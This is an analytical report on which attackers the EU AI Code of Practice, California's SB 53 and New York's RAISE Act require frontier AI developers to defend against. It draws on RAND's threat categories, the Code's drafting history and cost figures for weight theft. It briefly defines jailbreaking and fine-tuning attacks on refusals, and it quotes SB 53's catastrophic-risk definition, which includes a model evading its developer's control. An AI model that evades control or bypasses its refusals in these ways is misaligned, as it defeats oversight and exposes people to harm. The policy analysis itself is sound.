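# Which attackers the EU AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to defend against

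## The three sets of rules and what it means to name an adversary

Companies that build the most capable AI models protect them with safeguards, from background checks on staff to filters on what a model will answer. Three sets of rules now cover those safeguards: the European Union's AI Act, with its accompanying Code of Practice; California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53); and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect in January 2027. A safeguard that stops one attacker may do nothing against another, so much of what these rules require depends on which attackers, if any, a developer must plan for. Security specialists call such an attacker a threat actor, which can be a person, a group, a state or, in some of these texts, an AI system.

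Whether a company is secure against infiltration can't be judged without naming the attacker. Background checks on job applicants, which *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists among the measures for protecting unreleased models, show why. Suppose a criminal group wants a copy of a company's newest model and sends a member to apply for an engineering job. He has a fraud conviction and claims a degree he never earned, so a competent check exposes him and the company turns him away. A foreign intelligence service that wants the same model could spend two years preparing an applicant with a real degree, good references and no criminal record, or it could pressure an engineer who passed the check long ago. The same check, done with the same care, would find nothing wrong with either person.

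### Theft and misuse

The applicant in the example was a thief. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights (the Code calls them "parameters"), and anyone who copies them has the model. Here, theft means taking or leaking the weights, and misuse means causing harm with a model someone already has access to, often through an ordinary account.

The two call for different defences. A thief has to break into the company's systems or find help inside, and the company answers with encryption, access controls and vetting. A misuser has to get past the model's refusals. He may try jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the model answers what its developer trained it to refuse, or a fine-tuning attack, which means training the model a little further until the refusals disappear. Samwald and colleagues put the two problems under separate headings. Commitment 5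 of the Code covers "safety mitigations", which must hold up against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Commitment 6 covers "security mitigations" against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. (Unauthorised access makes Commitment 6 slightly wider than theft in the strict sense, since an intruder who runs a model without copying it also falls under it.)

The difference is easiest to see when a company releases a model's weights publicly. Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once anyone can download its parameters, and it never applies to a model less capable than one already available for download, because neither is worth stealing. Commitment 5 has no such exemption, because people can still misuse an openly released model. Signatories must consider the model's release strategy when they choose safety mitigations.

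Stealing a model's weights also defeats most safeguards against misuse, because the thief can train away the model's refusals and run it on his own machines, where the company cannot filter his requests or close his account. The thieves and misusers a company should worry about may still be quite different people. A lone novice with a paid account is a serious concern if the model can supply the expertise he lacks, but he is unlikely to break into a data centre. A company's list of the thieves it plans for is therefore a poor guide to the misusers it plans for, and a rule about one list does not necessarily cover the other.

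### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The binding European text is the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is risk specific to the most capable of these models that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In practice, the category is defined by the amount of computation used in training. A compliance summary titled *EU AI Act* puts the threshold above 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Article 55 has no revenue threshold.

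Two of its duties relate to misuse. Providers must test their models adversarially and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from use of the model. The duty relevant to theft is to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, part of the explanatory preamble, extends that protection, "if appropriate", throughout the model's lifecycle, and *Recital 114* applies it whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product.

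Whether protection is "adequate" depends on the attacker, and Article 55 does not specify one. Protection adequate against the criminal group in the example would be inadequate against the intelligence service, and a provider could not tell from Article 55 alone which of them the legislators had in mind.

The Code of Practice fills part of that gap. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its Safety and Security Chapter, and published the finished Code on 10 July 2025. In the rest of this report, "the Code" means that chapter, and a "signatory" is a company that has signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance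 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A duty to name attackers that appears only in the Code binds only the companies that chose to rely on the Code. A company outside it still has to persuade the Commission that its protection is adequate. It is hard to see how it could do so without naming the attackers it protects against, but Article 55 does not require it to name them. Samwald and colleagues note among the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, whereas compliance with a harmonised standard would give a provider a legal presumption of conformity. Providers may rely on codes only until such a standard appears,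 so the standard could eventually replace the Code's attackers with its own, or name none.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers of models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, but the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

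### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

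SB 53 chiefly requires a company to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it approaches ten matters connected with catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The ten matters include securing unreleased weights and applying mitigations against catastrophic risk, so California also treats theft and misuse separately, though less visibly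 than the Code does. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the statute as a disclosure law.

New York adopted nearly the same text as California after a longer process. Its legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to *California's SB 53*, a comparison published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, while the bill was awaiting a decision. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its text was replaced entirely with California's, then agreed with its sponsor, Assemblymember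 Alex Bores, on a version that used much of the Californian wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed them on 11 March and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

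The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article, including its ban on unreasonably risky deployment, and replaces it with one built around a published framework, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The old ban named no attacker, but a court applying it would probably have had to decide which misusers a developer should reasonably have foreseen. A duty to publish a framework raises that question much less directly.

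The amended Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. It does not cover companies that only build on other firms' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

Under these thresholds, the same company can face full duties in the EU but only limited ones in California and New York. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Europe and both states. In the EU, it must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including adequate cybersecurity. In California and New York, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and report serious incidents.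 It does not have to publish a framework, so it does not have to describe how it protects its weights.

Both state laws are also less legally secure than the European rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts) it. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in spring 2026 that an executive order by President Trump had directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and judged that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

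### Four duties a law could impose

A law that "requires companies to defend against" an attacker could impose any of several duties. The four below each come with an invented clause, to show that a legislature could enact that duty alone.

1. A duty to name attackers: *"A developer shall list the attackers it plans to stop."* A company could write "bored teenagers" and comply in full. It need not explain the choice or stop any teenagers.
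2. A duty to withstand a minimum attacker, the weakest one a company may plan for: *"A developer shall keep its weights out of the reach of organised criminal groups."* Here the legislature has done the naming. The company need not write anything down, provided that the criminals fail.
3. A duty to justify the choice: *"A developer that does not plan for attacks by foreign states shall tell the regulator why."* "Because it would cost too much" is an answer, and with that answer the company has met the clause.
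4. A duty to keep to the choice: *"A developer shall follow the security policy it publishes."* If the policy mentions no attackers, the clause holds the company to none.

Justifying the choice of attackers is different from explaining how the safeguards work, though the two are easy to confuse. A company might show convincingly that its encryption and vetting would defeat a criminal group without ever explaining why it considered only criminal groups. For the company in the opening example, the explanation of that choice is the one that matters.

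Who receives the list also matters. Publishing it can help attackers by showing them that a company's security doesn't cover attackers like them. A company can be franker with a regulator, and Article 55 protects what providers submit under it with confidentiality rules. California and New York chose publication instead, but they let developers redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows.

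A law that requires companies to follow their own policies, but sets no minimum for those policies, gives them a reason to be vague. A company that names a formidable attacker makes a promise it could break, and it can mostly avoid that risk by writing only of "robust protections". The argument for such a law is that publication also puts pressure on companies, because customers, rivals and journalists can compare their policies. The California Legislature adopted roughly this reasoning in its findings, which state that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". How well this works depends on whether companies write anything specific enough to compare.

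A set of rules can impose any of the four duties for theft but not for misuse, or the reverse, so each set has to be checked separately for both. On a first reading, the three sets differ considerably. Measure 6.1 of the Code requires signatories to name threat actors, including certain classes of attacker, in a Security Goal, but the measure covers security and not misuse. The two state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks for both theft and misuse, but name no class of attacker more specific than "internal or external parties".

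## Non-state attackers from outside: the class the EU Code defines in numbers

Measure 6.1 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define a Security Goal that names the threat actors their security is meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, signatories must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of their models. So if a company is training a model that will be much more worth stealing than the one it sells today, it can't decide which attackers to defend against by looking only at the current model.

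The three classes of attacker that follow "including" in the measure are requirements, because the Code's glossary defines the word as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is "the minimum required by the term referred to". A signatory therefore can't write a Security Goal about opportunistic hackers alone. A goal that leaves out non-state external threats is incomplete, and one that covers all three classes may still need more. Where the drafters wanted to offer suggestions, they used other words, such as "e.g." or "examples". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats the classes as required, saying that the goal "must specify" the attackers and listing the same three.

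Few companies have this duty. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

Non-state external threats are the only one of the three classes that the Code defines in numbers. Its glossary describes insider threats by their access to the company and does not define "other expected threat actors".

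### Ten professionals and a million euros

Non-state external threats are hostile operations by non-state actors that meet three conditions:

- The actors are "roughly comparable" to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- They spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation.
- They already have major cyberattack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

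If a gang of ten spends four months trying to steal a model, a budget of EUR 1 million comes to EUR 25,000 for each of the 40 person-months. If the budget includes pay, that EUR 25,000 must cover wages, rented servers, travel and bribes. If the gang's members work for a share of the proceeds, they can spend the whole million on tools and bribes. The Code doesn't define "budget", so either reading is possible. It also doesn't define "several months", and the same money comes to about EUR 33,000 per person-month over three months but EUR 12,500 over eight.

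Whether the budget includes the gang's existing infrastructure probably matters more. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), examined how thieves might take AI models. It used $500,000 as an example of what someone might estimate for buying or developing a single flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code remotely. Buying such a flaw would use roughly half the gang's budget, but a gang that already owns one still has the full million to spend on "the specific operation". RAND warned that cost estimates can mislead for this reason, although it had in mind persistent and especially state-backed attackers, who reuse their tools and so spend far less on one more attack than they spent building the capability. Because the Code's gang starts with "major" infrastructure, a signatory should probably assume that the gang's tools cost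 well over EUR 1 million to assemble.

The headcount is also loose. Three people with AI tools that do the work of seven more would fit a natural reading of "roughly comparable", since the comparison is with what ten professionals can do. On that reading, more groups will enter the class as the tools improve, even if the Code is not amended. A signatory could object that the definition compares only the actors themselves, not their software, with ten professionals. But the recitals call for a purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk, and for that purpose the strength of the attack matters more than the number of attackers.

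### RAND's third category

RAND had already described this attacker. It consulted experts and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and capabilities behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reproduces the definitions.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
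|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but fewer resources |
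| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

The Code's wording follows RAND's definition of OC3 almost phrase by phrase. Both definitions list ten experienced professionals, several months, a budget of one million, major infrastructure and no prior access, in that order. Both use the phrases "total budget of up to" and "on the specific operation". The glossary doesn't credit RAND, but Measure 7.3 of the Code names RAND's 2024 report as relevant guidance, so the drafters knew it.

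The drafters changed RAND's definition in three ways. They gave the million in euros. They also put insiders in a separate class, whereas RAND included them in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment, though only some of the measures are the same. Finally, OC3 covers operations "less capable than or comparable to" ten professionals, but the Code keeps only "comparable". Read literally, the Code's class excludes a lone hacker as too weak. This should make little practical difference, because defences that stop ten professionals will usually stop one.

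The Code's addition of "non-state" matters more. RAND sorts operations by strength and treats the category titles as illustrations. If an intelligence service sent ten people after a model for four months on a small budget, without using its wider resources, RAND could class the operation as OC3. The same operation falls outside the Code's numerical class because a state runs it, even though the company would need much the same defences.

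RAND's figures also suggest that the Code's budget figure is only approximate. A hundred people working for a year is 1,200 person-months, so OC4's $10 million comes to about $8,300 per person-month. That is a third of what the OC3 gang has if it works for four months. Specialists with state backing probably don't cost a third as much as criminals, so the figures look like rough orders of magnitude. RAND also describes its categories as thresholds along a continuum. If a signatory and the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these providers) ever disagree over whether a EUR 1.1 million attack belongs to the class, the budget figure will be too imprecise to settle the question.

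There is a decent case for setting a legal minimum at this point on the scale. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, so a regulator can expect fewer disputes over what the minimum attacker can do. The class also covers most of the 38 methods RAND listed that could help an attacker steal weights. RAND judged that eight of them were likely infeasible for anyone up to OC3 but feasible for stronger attackers. A company that plans only for the attackers the Code defines still has to consider the other 30.

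### A criminal group with EUR 5 million

The Code's definition is based on what a group spends on the specific operation, not on its total wealth. A criminal group that has collected EUR 5 million in ransoms therefore still falls within the class if ten of its members spend EUR 800,000 on stealing a frontier model. Every signatory must name this class of attackers.

If the group spends all EUR 5 million, the operation exceeds the limit, so a signatory doesn't have to plan for it as a non-state external threat. The signatory has to plan for it only if the group counts as one of the "other expected threat actors". In RAND's terms, the operation lies between OC3 and OC4, with an OC4-sized budget but no state behind it.

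How much the missing EUR 4 million matters depends on what limits the group. Defences that hold against a budget of EUR 1 million don't suddenly fail against a slightly larger one. If the company keeps its weights encrypted and gives only a few people access to them, extra money may help the group very little. But if the group lacks undisclosed software flaws to exploit, EUR 4 million would buy about eight more at RAND's example price, each giving it another chance to get in.

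The EUR 1 million limit is also low compared with what a thief would gain. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who expected to sell a stolen model for even a tenth of those sums would have good reason to spend several million on stealing it. On that argument, the limit is too low to serve as a minimum.

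The argument on the other side is about what companies can manage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that a company could probably defend its research know-how against OC3 attackers while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. Defending it against OC4 or OC5 would probably reshape how the company operates, and some of the measures might be impossible without government help. Know-how is harder to protect than weights, so the increase in difficulty is probably smaller for weights. The Code's minimum makes more sense as a statement of what a commercial company can reasonably withstand than as an estimate of what a thief would spend, so actual thieves may exceed it.

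### From naming the gang to stopping it

Measure 6.2 requires Signatories to implement "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal", including those in Appendix 4 of the Code. Because Measure 6.1 requires them to name the ten-person gang in that goal, the two measures in effect require them to defend against theft by at least that gang.

Appendix 4 has five parts:

- General security covers the company's network, its email, portable devices and software updates.
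- Protection of unreleased weights includes a register of every device that holds a copy, encryption, and restricted entry to data centres.
- Interface hardening limits which people and programs can reach the weights while a model is running, and how quickly data can leave.
- Insider protection includes background checks and sandboxes around models.
- Security assurance tests whether the rest works, for example by having people attack the company's systems on purpose (red-teaming).

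Each entry pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it. Signatories may replace the measure but not the objective. For instance, one objective in Appendix 4 is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit. The listed measure is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip. A company that keeps its keys in a different kind of secure hardware can continue to do so if its arrangement still prevents unauthorised access. Finding encryption inconvenient in its data centres would not allow it to drop the protection.

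A company can also complete the whole list in Appendix 4 and still fall short, because Measure 6.2 uses the word "including" too, and the glossary's definition applies again. The list is a minimum for the defences, just as the three classes are a minimum for the attackers. For example, none of the objectives in Appendix 4 deals specifically with the security of outside suppliers. RAND's Security Level 3, the benchmark for stopping OC3 attackers, requires a company to monitor and secure its full supply chain, including the air conditioners. Suppose the gang breaks into the firm that maintains the cooling at a data centre, and gets from there to the weights. A company that had implemented every measure in Appendix 4 but never considered its suppliers would struggle to argue that its defences were appropriate for stopping ten professionals with several months to look for a way in.

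Signatories may stage their defences "in line with the increase in model capabilities", so a company needn't guard a model in its first week of training as heavily as the finished one. The Code doesn't mention staging for the Security Goal, so outside non-state attackers belong in the goal throughout. This leaves a period in which a company has named an attacker that it can't yet stop. That should be harmless while the model is still weak, but less so if the company underestimates how quickly the model is improving and a defence arrives a month after the capability it was meant to guard.

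The Code is also vague about how reliably the defences must work. Under Appendix 4.5, signatories must obtain assurance that their security meets the goal, but they need independent external reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. RAND's benchmark for OC2, where the attacker is one capable professional with $10,000, already makes external reviews mandatory. For OC3 it adds advanced red-teaming by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The Code requires "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", and that entry does not bar a company from using its own staff.

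The Code also does not give a success rate. RAND defines its security levels by the attacks that a system can "likely thwart", and it rated each method of attack by the chance that a single operation could carry it out. It added that the combined chance of success rises when many groups try. If a company has a 95 per cent chance of defeating any one gang of the kind the Code describes, and ten such gangs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The Code addresses only indirectly whether that company counts as protected against non-state external threats. Commitment 6 requires that the systemic risks from theft be "acceptable", and signatories write their own criteria for that.

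### What the AI Office sees

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. Under Measure 7.3(3), the signatory must describe its Security Goal and all its security mitigations in the report, and explain how the mitigations meet the goal. If it has replaced any of the measures listed in Appendix 4, it must show that the replacement achieves the same objective.

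The explanation must cover how far the company's security aligns with international standards or other relevant guidance, and the measure gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. Since the Code took its definition of the attacker from OC3, the AI Office can use RAND's Security Level 3 as a checklist of defenses against the same attacker. That level includes dedicated devices for weights, approval by several people for sensitive operations, decoy systems to catch intruders (honeypots), and two independent layers of security. An official can go through the list and ask why a company lacks some of the items.

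A company that lacks some of the measures in RAND's OC3 benchmark may have a good reason. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the Code doesn't make the OC3 benchmark binding. The benchmark also combines the measures needed against outside gangs with those needed against insiders, so a missing measure may have been included only because of insiders. But if a company claims it can stop ten professionals and has few of the measures that RAND's experts thought necessary, it should explain why.

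Measure 7.3(3) does not require the company to explain why it chose its attackers. This doesn't matter for the ten-person gang, because the drafters made that choice. It does matter for a group that spends EUR 5 million, because a company that left such a group out of its Security Goal must show only how its defences meet the goal as written, and can do so in full without mentioning the group. The AI Office might still challenge the omission under Measure 7.2, which requires a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. An official could ask how the risk of theft can be acceptable if the company has considered only thieves with less than EUR 1 million to spend.

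### When a model no longer needs guarding

Commitment 6 exempts any model inferior to one that anyone can download, so a developer's duty to protect a model can end when someone else publishes a better one. How soon that happens depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. RAND cited a January 2024 press report about a leaked Mistral model that was nearing the performance of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. If, for illustration, the lag were ten months and a company launched a new flagship every four months, the Code would cover only its two or three newest flagships at any time. With a five-month lag, it would cover only the newest one or two. With a three-month lag, it would cover none of the company's released models in the last month before each launch, although it would still cover the unreleased next flagship if that model was better than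 anything available for download.

The lag also determines how much the gang gains from the theft. If it starts on launch day and needs four months, a ten-month lag leaves it with a model six months ahead of anything it could have downloaded. With a four-month lag, it has spent up to EUR 1 million on a model no better than one it could now download for free. The exemption is sensible to that extent, since it releases the company at about the time the theft would stop adding to the danger.

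The exemption is harder to apply when neither model is better at everything. Suppose a closed model is worse than a downloadable one at writing software and answering general questions, but much better at helping someone design a pathogen. Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether "inferior" means inferior overall or in every respect that matters. Elsewhere in the Code, a signatory that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one must compare both their general capabilities and those specific to the risk in question. The same approach would make sense here, and the purposive reading that the recitals call for supports it, so the closed model should stay protected. A company that wants to save money could argue for the overall comparison, and the text leaves some room for that argument.

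For the purposes of Commitment 6, the glossary defines "model" as a single version of a model. A company therefore can't exempt a full-strength version by showing that a weakened version is inferior to a downloadable model.

A model that never becomes exempt needs protection until the company publishes or securely deletes its weights. A company that takes such a model off the market but keeps the weights must go on guarding them against the same ten professionals.

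Commitment 6 applies until a model's weights "are made publicly available for download", and it doesn't require that the owner be the one to publish them. If the gang steals a model and posts it online, the victim's duty to guard that model probably ends. Weaker models owned by the victim's competitors also become exempt, because they are inferior to one that anyone can download. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

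## Whether the EU Code requires protection against foreign states

The numbers that define the ten-person gang don't apply to an intelligence service, because that class covers only non-state actors. No provision of the Code names a state as an attacker. There is nevertheless an argument that Measure 6.1 makes some signatories plan for one:

1. The classes of attacker listed in Measure 6.1 are a minimum.
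2. One of those classes is "other expected threat actors".
3. Foreign states are expected attackers of the most capable models.
4. So a signatory with such a model must include foreign states in its Security Goal.

The first premise is the safest because the glossary makes every item after "including" mandatory, so a signatory must name outside gangs and insiders even if it thinks neither will attack. The second premise is also true, but the class it refers to can be empty. A signatory must name other attackers only if they are "expected", so a company that rightly expects no others can comply by naming just those two classes.

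The list alone doesn't settle whether the Code requires protection against foreign states. The word "non-state" limits only the first class, so the third class can include states. But the third class also covers other attackers, such as a criminal group that spends EUR 5 million or a rival company that pays hackers EUR 20 million. Whether the Code requires protection against states therefore depends on the word "expected".

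However "expected" is interpreted, the Code covers infiltration by a foreign state's agents. Its definition of insider threats includes "perpetrators of industrial espionage operations that have infiltrated their target", and it doesn't require them to work for a private employer. A signatory must therefore plan for an engineer who secretly takes orders from a foreign intelligence service, at least as an insider threat. It is unclear whether the Code also covers state operations from outside, such as hackers breaking into the company's network.

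### What "expected" means

Measure 6.1 does not specify whether an expected attacker is one the signatory actually expects or one a well-informed company in its position would expect. Suppose a company's security team warns that hackers working for a foreign government have been probing its network for months, and the board dismisses the warning. If only the board's actual belief matters, the company can leave states out of its Security Goal.

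The company would have a fair textual argument, because the Code uses objective tests elsewhere. Measure 4.2 applies when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that risks will become unacceptable, and Measure 7.6 applies when a signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier justification no longer holds. Measure 6.1 could have used the phrase "reasonably foreseeable threat actors", but it doesn't.

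The objective reading still fits the text better. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to take into account their models' current and expected capabilities, which would make little sense if a sincere belief were enough. The Code also uses "expected" in Appendix 3.2, which requires signatories to match a model's "expected use context" when testing it, as informed by the uses they have planned and the uses of similar models that they know about. That expectation has to follow from facts the signatory has, and the board in the example had the relevant facts.

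"Expected" may also require a higher probability than "foreseeable". A homeowner can foresee a burglary without expecting one this year. Suppose a company estimates a 15 per cent chance each year that a foreign state will try to steal its weights. An attempt is unlikely in any one year, but the probability of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 per cent, if the annual chance stays the same and the years are independent. Whether the company expects an attack therefore depends on the period it considers, which the Code doesn't specify. A period of several years seems reasonable. Any single model may lose its protection within five years because a better one has become available for download, but the Security Goal covers the company's models together, and a frontier developer usually has a newer one to protect.

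Other language versions can't resolve the question, because the European Commission officially published the Code in English only. Guidance from the AI Office could largely settle it, even in a single paragraph, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the Office on the AI Act. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, describes them as clarifying definitions and articles of the Act. The phrase "other expected threat actors", however, comes from the Code. The brief also proposes three technical changes for the next review of the Code, due by 2027, but none of them concerns this phrase.

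### States in the earlier drafts

The drafters dealt with states more openly before the final version. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that the drafters invited comments in the first draft on which cybersecurity standards should apply. In the second draft, they chose RAND's security levels. Level 3 (SL3) is RAND's benchmark for stopping the ten-person gang, and SL4 and SL5 are for stopping the state-scale operations it calls OC4 and OC5.

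The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed every signatory to SL3 protection against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats". It only "encouraged" SL4 or above for signatories that "expect to face attempts" at theft by "state-level adversaries".

In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) replaced that encouragement with a requirement. Signatories had to implement at least SL4 or its equivalent "if they reasonably foresee security threats from RAND OC4-level adversaries". Because the standard was reasonableness, a company could breach the requirement even if it sincerely expected no attack.

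| Version | Attackers every signatory had to plan for | Rule on other attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders (SL3) | SL4 or above encouraged if signatories expect attempts by states |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "Non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders (at least SL3) | At least SL4 required if signatories reasonably foresee OC4-level threats |
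| Final Code, July 2025 | Non-state external threats and insider threats | Security Goal must include "other expected threat actors"; no security level given |

A company can argue that the drafters wrote an explicit duty to prepare for state-scale attacks and then deleted it, so they must have decided against it. The politics of the period give this argument some support. Torchio and Goodger found significant concessions, particularly in the last few months of drafting. They describe strong industry opposition to strict rules on risk, and attempts by the US administration to influence the discussions. But their examples of deleted text concern other provisions, such as whistleblower protection, so the examples show only that the drafters were under pressure to weaken the text.

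The deletion has another possible explanation. The drafters removed RAND's levels as requirements throughout the Code, including the SL3 level that had applied to everyone. They plainly didn't mean to drop protection against criminal gangs, because they wrote RAND's description of such gangs into the glossary. They may likewise have kept protection against states by moving them into the third class when they removed SL4. They had already said in the third draft that they were moving to an "outcome-based approach" after complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive, and letting each signatory define a goal goes further in that direction. The word "expected" also favours this explanation, because the attackers that a signatory might "expect" in the second draft's security commitment were states.

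On balance, the drafting history supports including states in the Security Goal when a signatory has reason to expect attacks from them. It gives much less support to any particular standard of defence. The SL4 duty was dropped between March and July, and Appendix 4 contains no separate measures for states. A signatory that names a foreign service must implement "appropriate" mitigations against it, but the Code sets no required benchmark for what is appropriate.

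The final text is also narrower on state attackers. In the third draft, "non-state-level" described an attacker's strength, so the minimum that applied to everyone could include a small team from an intelligence service. Under the final wording, the same team working from outside the company is covered only if it counts as an "other expected" actor.

The earlier drafts also protected "associated assets", such as unreleased training methods, whereas Commitment 6 protects models and their physical infrastructure. A state with its own chips and engineers might prefer to steal the methods, because it could use them to train a comparable model without copying the original. Even if a signatory named that state in its Security Goal, Commitment 6 would not expressly require it to protect the methods.

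### Whether states are expected attackers

The third premise has to hold for the particular signatory, and it is most plausible for the few companies with the most capable models. A company whose model is much less capable than several others could reasonably say that a state would steal one of the better models instead.

There is a strong financial case for stealing a leading company's model, since even an OC4 operation would cost far less than the training runs whose costs RAND cited. A state can use the model itself, while a criminal group would have to find a buyer. States also have more ways to break in, so a company could stop a criminal group and still be vulnerable to a state.

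A signatory's own risk assessment may provide further evidence that foreign states would want its model. Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to consider whether its model could help someone carry out large-scale cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Measure 1.1 also requires it to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. Under Measure 6.1, it must consider those expected capabilities when it names the attackers in its Security Goal. If a company tells the AI Office that within nine months it expects to have a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power grids, it could hardly claim in its Security Goal that no foreign intelligence service would want the model.

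By this argument, a state has a reason to steal a model and probably the means, but that doesn't show that any state has tried. Better evidence would be an intrusion that a company had traced to a foreign government, or a warning from its own country's security service. A company that has neither may still have been targeted, since intelligence services try to avoid detection. Recital (g) of the Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed because the scientific data are missing or poor, and the same caution is sensible when evidence is missing because attackers hide.

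Under Measures 1.3 and 7.6, serious incidents and near misses involving similar models can also be grounds for a signatory to reassess its framework and update its Model Report. If a developer learns that an intelligence service has tried to steal a competitor's model of about the same capability, it has a specific reason to expect an attempt to steal its own.

### Proportionality and cost

Recital (c) requires mitigations to be proportionate to the systemic risks and doesn't mention the company's costs. A company could still object that preparing for a state would cost far too much, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' doubts about defending know-how against OC4 attackers lend that objection some support. The third draft also helps the company's case a little, because one of its drafting principles was that measures shouldn't impose a burden "excessive in relation to the end sought". Recital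 (c) doesn't repeat that principle.

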